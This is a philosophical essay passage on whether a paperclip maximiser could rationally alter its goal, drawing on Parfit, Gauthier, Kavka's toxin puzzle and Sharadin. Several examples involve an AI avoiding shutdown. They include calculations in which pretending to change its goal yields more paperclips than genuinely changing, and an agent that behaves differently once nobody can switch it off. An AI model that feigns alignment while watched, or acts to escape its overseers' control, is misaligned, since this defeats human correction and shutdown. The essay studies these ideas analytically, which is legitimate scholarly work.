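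The same defence works for the paperclip maximiser. Its goal is as many paperclips as possible, and being a maximiser doesn't count towards that. If an agent would get 450 paperclips by giving up the goal and only 100 by keeping it, giving it up serves the goal better. If every maximiser were in this position, the goal would be best served if no agent had it. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory, and he argues that this wouldn't make it false.

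Direct self-defeat is impossible for a single maximiser, because if its acts over its whole existence lead to the most paperclips they could, each act was right by the maximiser's own standard. But two agents that each care only about their own paperclips, as in the earlier example about sharing tools, can both choose correctly and still make 100 each when they could have made 300. Parfit calls this direct collective self-defeat.

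It can't happen to two maximisers that both count everyone's paperclips, because they have the same aim. But they can still fail to coordinate. Suppose they make 100 paperclips in total if both stay at an old factory, 300 if both move to a new one, and none if only one moves. If both stay, neither could have increased the total by moving alone. Parfit would say that their aim fails to direct them to the best outcome, but doesn't direct them away from it.

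### Can an agent do better by aiming at something else?

The best-known indirectly self-defeating aim is happiness. People who think too much about their own pleasure get less of it, because many pleasures come only to those absorbed in something else. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this the paradox of hedonism.

Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who believes that happiness is what makes her life go well. Her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding but also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she cared just as much but worked less hard. However, she would work less hard only if she cared less, and then her work would bore her. So keeping the desire is best for her happiness, even though it sometimes makes her act in ways that reduce her happiness.

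The philosopher Peter Railton described a more deliberate version in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His sophisticated hedonist wants the happiest life he can have, but he doesn't try to work out which option would make him happiest every time he makes a choice. He cares about his friends and projects for their own sake. He would still change how he lived if he found that another way of living would make him happier.

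Railton's hedonist is still pursuing happiness in a clear sense, because he would change how he lives if it stopped making him happy. By contrast, a maximiser that has genuinely changed its goal would go on sharing with the engineers even if sharing stopped leading to more paperclips. A sophisticated maximiser would share only as long as this served its goal, which is what the engineers fear.

The paradox of hedonism also depends on the fact that what Kate cares about partly determines how happy she is. Paperclips are different, because wire bends the same way whatever the agent bending it wants. A maximiser may make more paperclips by calculating less, but this changes only its method. Caring less about paperclips would help it make more of them only if someone else responds to what the maximiser cares about, or if having the goal uses up resources.

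### Are the later acts rational?

A rational choice can lead to irrational acts. In an example that Parfit bases on Schelling's work, a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. Giving in is dangerous because the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify him, but refusing is dangerous too. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and he begs the robber to go ahead. The robber can no longer influence him with threats, so has nothing to gain by staying. Parfit thinks any plausible theory will count taking the drug as rational, though what the man does under its influence may be thoroughly irrational. He calls such cases "rational irrationality".

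Gauthier disagrees about the later acts, because he holds that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that best serves the agent's aims. Stephen Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986) describes how Gauthier moves from the claim that agents should accept this view to the claim that it is correct. If Gauthier is right, a maximiser that rationally made itself honest would also act rationally, even by its original goal, each time it gave up paperclips to keep its word.

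Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this view on a desert island. Another islander has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can make Parfit his slave. Parfit escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which the other man can see. One day the man forgets, and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit refuses, and both of them die. He considers three versions of Gauthier's view:

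- **First version:** it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. This implies that refusing the coconut was rational, which Gauthier once accepted.
- **Second version:** you must also still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. Gauthier later moved to this version. But suppose the disposition had already saved Parfit's life, and a rescue party has just landed. He should still refuse the coconut and die, because the past benefit outweighs the present cost.
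- **Third version:** you must have reason to believe that having the disposition is making your life go better now. Parfit could then hand over the coconut. But it would also be rational to break a promise whenever one could do so secretly and profitably, which Gauthier wanted to rule out.

Gauthier also argued that if we accept a policy, we can't consistently reject the acts that it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only that the man with the safe be insane, and that his destructive acts are unwelcome side effects. Gauthier objected that those acts are useful, because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then achieves nothing by burning his own manuscripts, but on Gauthier's view it would still be rational for him to do so.

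Parfit argues that even if believing Gauthier's view would benefit us, that would not make it true. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that nobody can act rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

Using Parfit's distinction between a policy and its side effects, we can assess each of the maximiser's acts after its change by asking how many paperclips there would be if it omitted that act. While the engineers are watching and can still switch it off, they would probably do so if it refused to share a spool, so sharing the spool is still a means to more paperclips. Once nobody can switch it off, giving away a spool that would make 500 paperclips only reduces the total by 500.

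The dispute between Gauthier and Parfit matters less for the paperclip maximiser than for Parfit's islander, who still wants to live when he refuses the coconut. The changed maximiser no longer wants only paperclips, so sharing is means-rational given its new goal whether or not Gauthier is right. If he is right, sharing is also a rational way to pursue the old goal, but Parfit's objections seem to me good reasons to reject that.

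### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) separates the benefit of an intention from the act even more sharply. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. An online version, *Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, makes clear that the money arrives by morning and that you don't have to drink. By the afternoon, drinking can't affect whether you have the money. You know this at midnight, so it seems you can't form the intention.

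On the first two versions of Gauthier's view, you can sincerely intend to drink. Forming the intention would bring you a million dollars and only a day's illness, so drinking would be rational. The third version gives the opposite result, because by the afternoon the intention would bring you only illness. So the versions that solve this puzzle have trouble with the coconut. On Parfit's view, it would be rational to make yourself intend to drink, perhaps by hypnosis, but irrational to drink.

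A maximiser could gain paperclips by editing its goal. Suppose a buyer will send it wire for 1,000 paperclips in the morning if, at midnight, it intends to melt down 50 of its existing paperclips in the afternoon. It can't intend this while it values only paperclips. So it adds 60 points to its utility function for melting the 50, which makes melting them worth 10 points after subtracting the 50 lost paperclips. It gets the wire, melts the 50 and ends up 950 paperclips ahead. If a power cut stopped the melting, it would be 1,000 ahead, because all the benefit came from the edit and the melting only reduced it.

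Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, points out that Kavka assumes a perfect test of intention, but current estimates put the accuracy of lie detection at about 70 to 80%. If the buyer's test is right 80% of the time, an agent that edits its goal expects 0.8 × 1,000 − 50 = 750 extra paperclips, and one that only claims to have the intention expects 200. Editing is the better choice if the test is right more than 52.5% of the time. Wapner finds that the action his model recommends is irrational, and he thinks this failure reveals something about the nature of intention. The maximiser avoids that problem because the edit makes the act rational by its new goal.

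### What the changed agent does with its old goal

In a story told by Miller and colleagues, long after a paperclip maximiser first changes its goal, it comes to give a third of the weight to each of paperclips, its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. It eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, which would now serve its original goal, but it no longer wants to.

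It then starts to worry that its past self hid a virus that will restore the old goal. It remembers that it wasn't clever enough to build one, but its past self might have given it false memories, so it searches anyway. It considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk of returning to the old goal is too low to justify this.

Suppose the agent's new goal assigns a value of 1,000 to carrying on, −10,000 to turning back into a paperclip maximiser, and 0 to destroying itself. The agent should destroy itself only if the chance of turning back is above one in eleven. If the chance is 1%, it should give up as much as 110 in value for a search certain to find and remove the virus. The argument for goal preservation now gives the agent a reason to protect itself from its original goal.

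The change works only because it is hard to reverse. If the engineers thought the agent would return to its old goal as soon as it was safe, the change would reassure them no more than a promise. But this also limits how many paperclips the agent can make. Suppose that, once the agent is beyond anyone's control, it has enough wire for 900,000 paperclips. A pure maximiser would make all of them, but the changed agent makes only 300,000. If the change raises the agent's chance of surviving until then from 10% to 90%, it raises the expected number of paperclips from 90,000 to 270,000. The agent can't also make the other 600,000, because the engineers would not have trusted an agent that was going to make them.

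The original goal can also keep some influence if the agent, before allying with a thumbtack maximiser, adds a large penalty for any further change that would be worse by its original goal. Suppose the allies value paperclips and thumbtacks equally and make 1,000 of each. If the paperclip-hating ally from the earlier example offered them 3,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips, accepting would better serve their joint goal, but the penalty would make the former paperclip maximiser refuse.

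The penalty can block a change but can't restore the old goal, because the agent still judges its options by the joint goal. Even so, Miller and colleagues warn that partners will trust an agent less if its past goals have made its present one easier to change. They think a maximiser that started with such a safeguard would probably never reduce the weight on paperclips to zero. At the end of their story, paperclips carry only a small share of the weight, but the agent controls so much that it still devotes enormous resources to them. Most of its rivals now care a little about paperclips too. The original maximiser might have been pleased with this outcome, even though no agent now has paperclips as its only goal.

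### When is a change of goal a means?

An action is usually a means to a goal if it promotes it, but philosophers disagree about what promoting a goal involves. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts from the idea that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving it more likely. We then have to say more likely than what, and he finds problems with three answers:

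- **Than if the agent did nothing.** If a job applicant called Artie will get the job only by doing nothing, doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't be more likely to succeed than itself. In the same way, keeping one's goal by leaving it alone could never promote it.
- **Than if the agent didn't do this.** Suppose a maximiser that didn't change its goal would install a sharing device that worked equally well. Changing its goal would then not count as promoting paperclips, even if both options were far better than carrying on as before.
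- **Than just before the agent acted.** Artie has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. Because he will very probably publish regularly, his chance beforehand is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would therefore count as setting him back, which Sharadin finds absurd.

Sharadin's preferred repair is to compare one action with another. In the shutdown example, changing the maximiser's goal promotes its original goal compared with keeping it, because the maximiser expects 450 paperclips if it changes and 100 if it doesn't. Changing doesn't promote the original goal compared with pretending to change, if pretending would yield an expected 720 paperclips. On this view, there is no further question of whether changing is a means "full stop", unless the context makes clear what we are comparing it with.

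The paperclip maximiser can't choose by probability of success alone, because its goal can be achieved to different degrees. In the shutdown example, changing its goal gives it a 90% chance of making 500 paperclips, and keeping its goal gives it a 10% chance of making 1,000. Changing therefore raises the chance of at least 400 paperclips from 10% to 90%, but lowers the chance of at least 600 from 10% to zero. Expected utility resolves this by comparing the average number of paperclips each option would produce, weighted by probability. Sharadin also discusses accounts on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. For example, an agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach is closer to its goal if it has counted 99% of them instead of 50%.

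Whether the maximiser's choice to change its goal is rational depends on its own probabilities. Suppose the engineers have secretly decided never to shut it down, but it has good evidence that they will. By its own estimate, changing its goal is the better option, so choosing to change is rational. But the change actually results in 500 fewer paperclips, so it is not an effective means of making more. The engineers' estimates matter only because they affect what the engineers do. If the changed agent later discovered the truth, this wouldn't make the original choice irrational or give the agent a reason to change back.

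Sharadin uses his account against Bostrom's claim that almost any superintelligence would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. A superintelligence may well have reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than none, but it will seldom have only those two options, and many goals give it no reason to prefer extreme amounts to moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum, for example, is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. The argument doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, because it can nearly always use more wire.

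### Do these cases refute the orthogonality thesis?

Miller and colleagues first called their paper *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, then added "Strong" before "Orthogonality" for publication. Their draft had already claimed counterexamples only to the strong thesis, which is that in every environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.

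Whether the shutdown example refutes the strong thesis depends on what "compatible" means. If it means that an agent could have both high intelligence and the paperclip goal at some moment, the example does not refute the thesis, because a maximiser that changes its goal for the sake of paperclips must first be intelligent enough to see the benefit while still having paperclips as its only goal. If it means that an agent could keep both, the thesis fails, because in some environments a clever maximiser will change its goal and in others it will die if it doesn't.

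But on that reading the strong thesis is very easy to refute. Someone with a brain scanner could refute it just as well by destroying every paperclip maximiser he found, which would show nothing about how intelligence is related to goals. Miller and colleagues have a better reason for linking the two, which is that a less intelligent agent might not see that changing its goal would help. They acknowledge that most of their cases could instead count against goal preservation. Goal preservation seems to me the more natural target, since the agent is using its intelligence to serve the goal it has.

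Müller and Cannon expect a general intelligence to reflect on its goal and think it might reject it. These cases give that view little support, because the maximiser never concludes that paperclips are not worth having. An agent whose only goal was to cure diseases would have the same reason to change its goal if its engineers were going to shut it down for having it. A threat from a different group could push either agent towards a worse goal.
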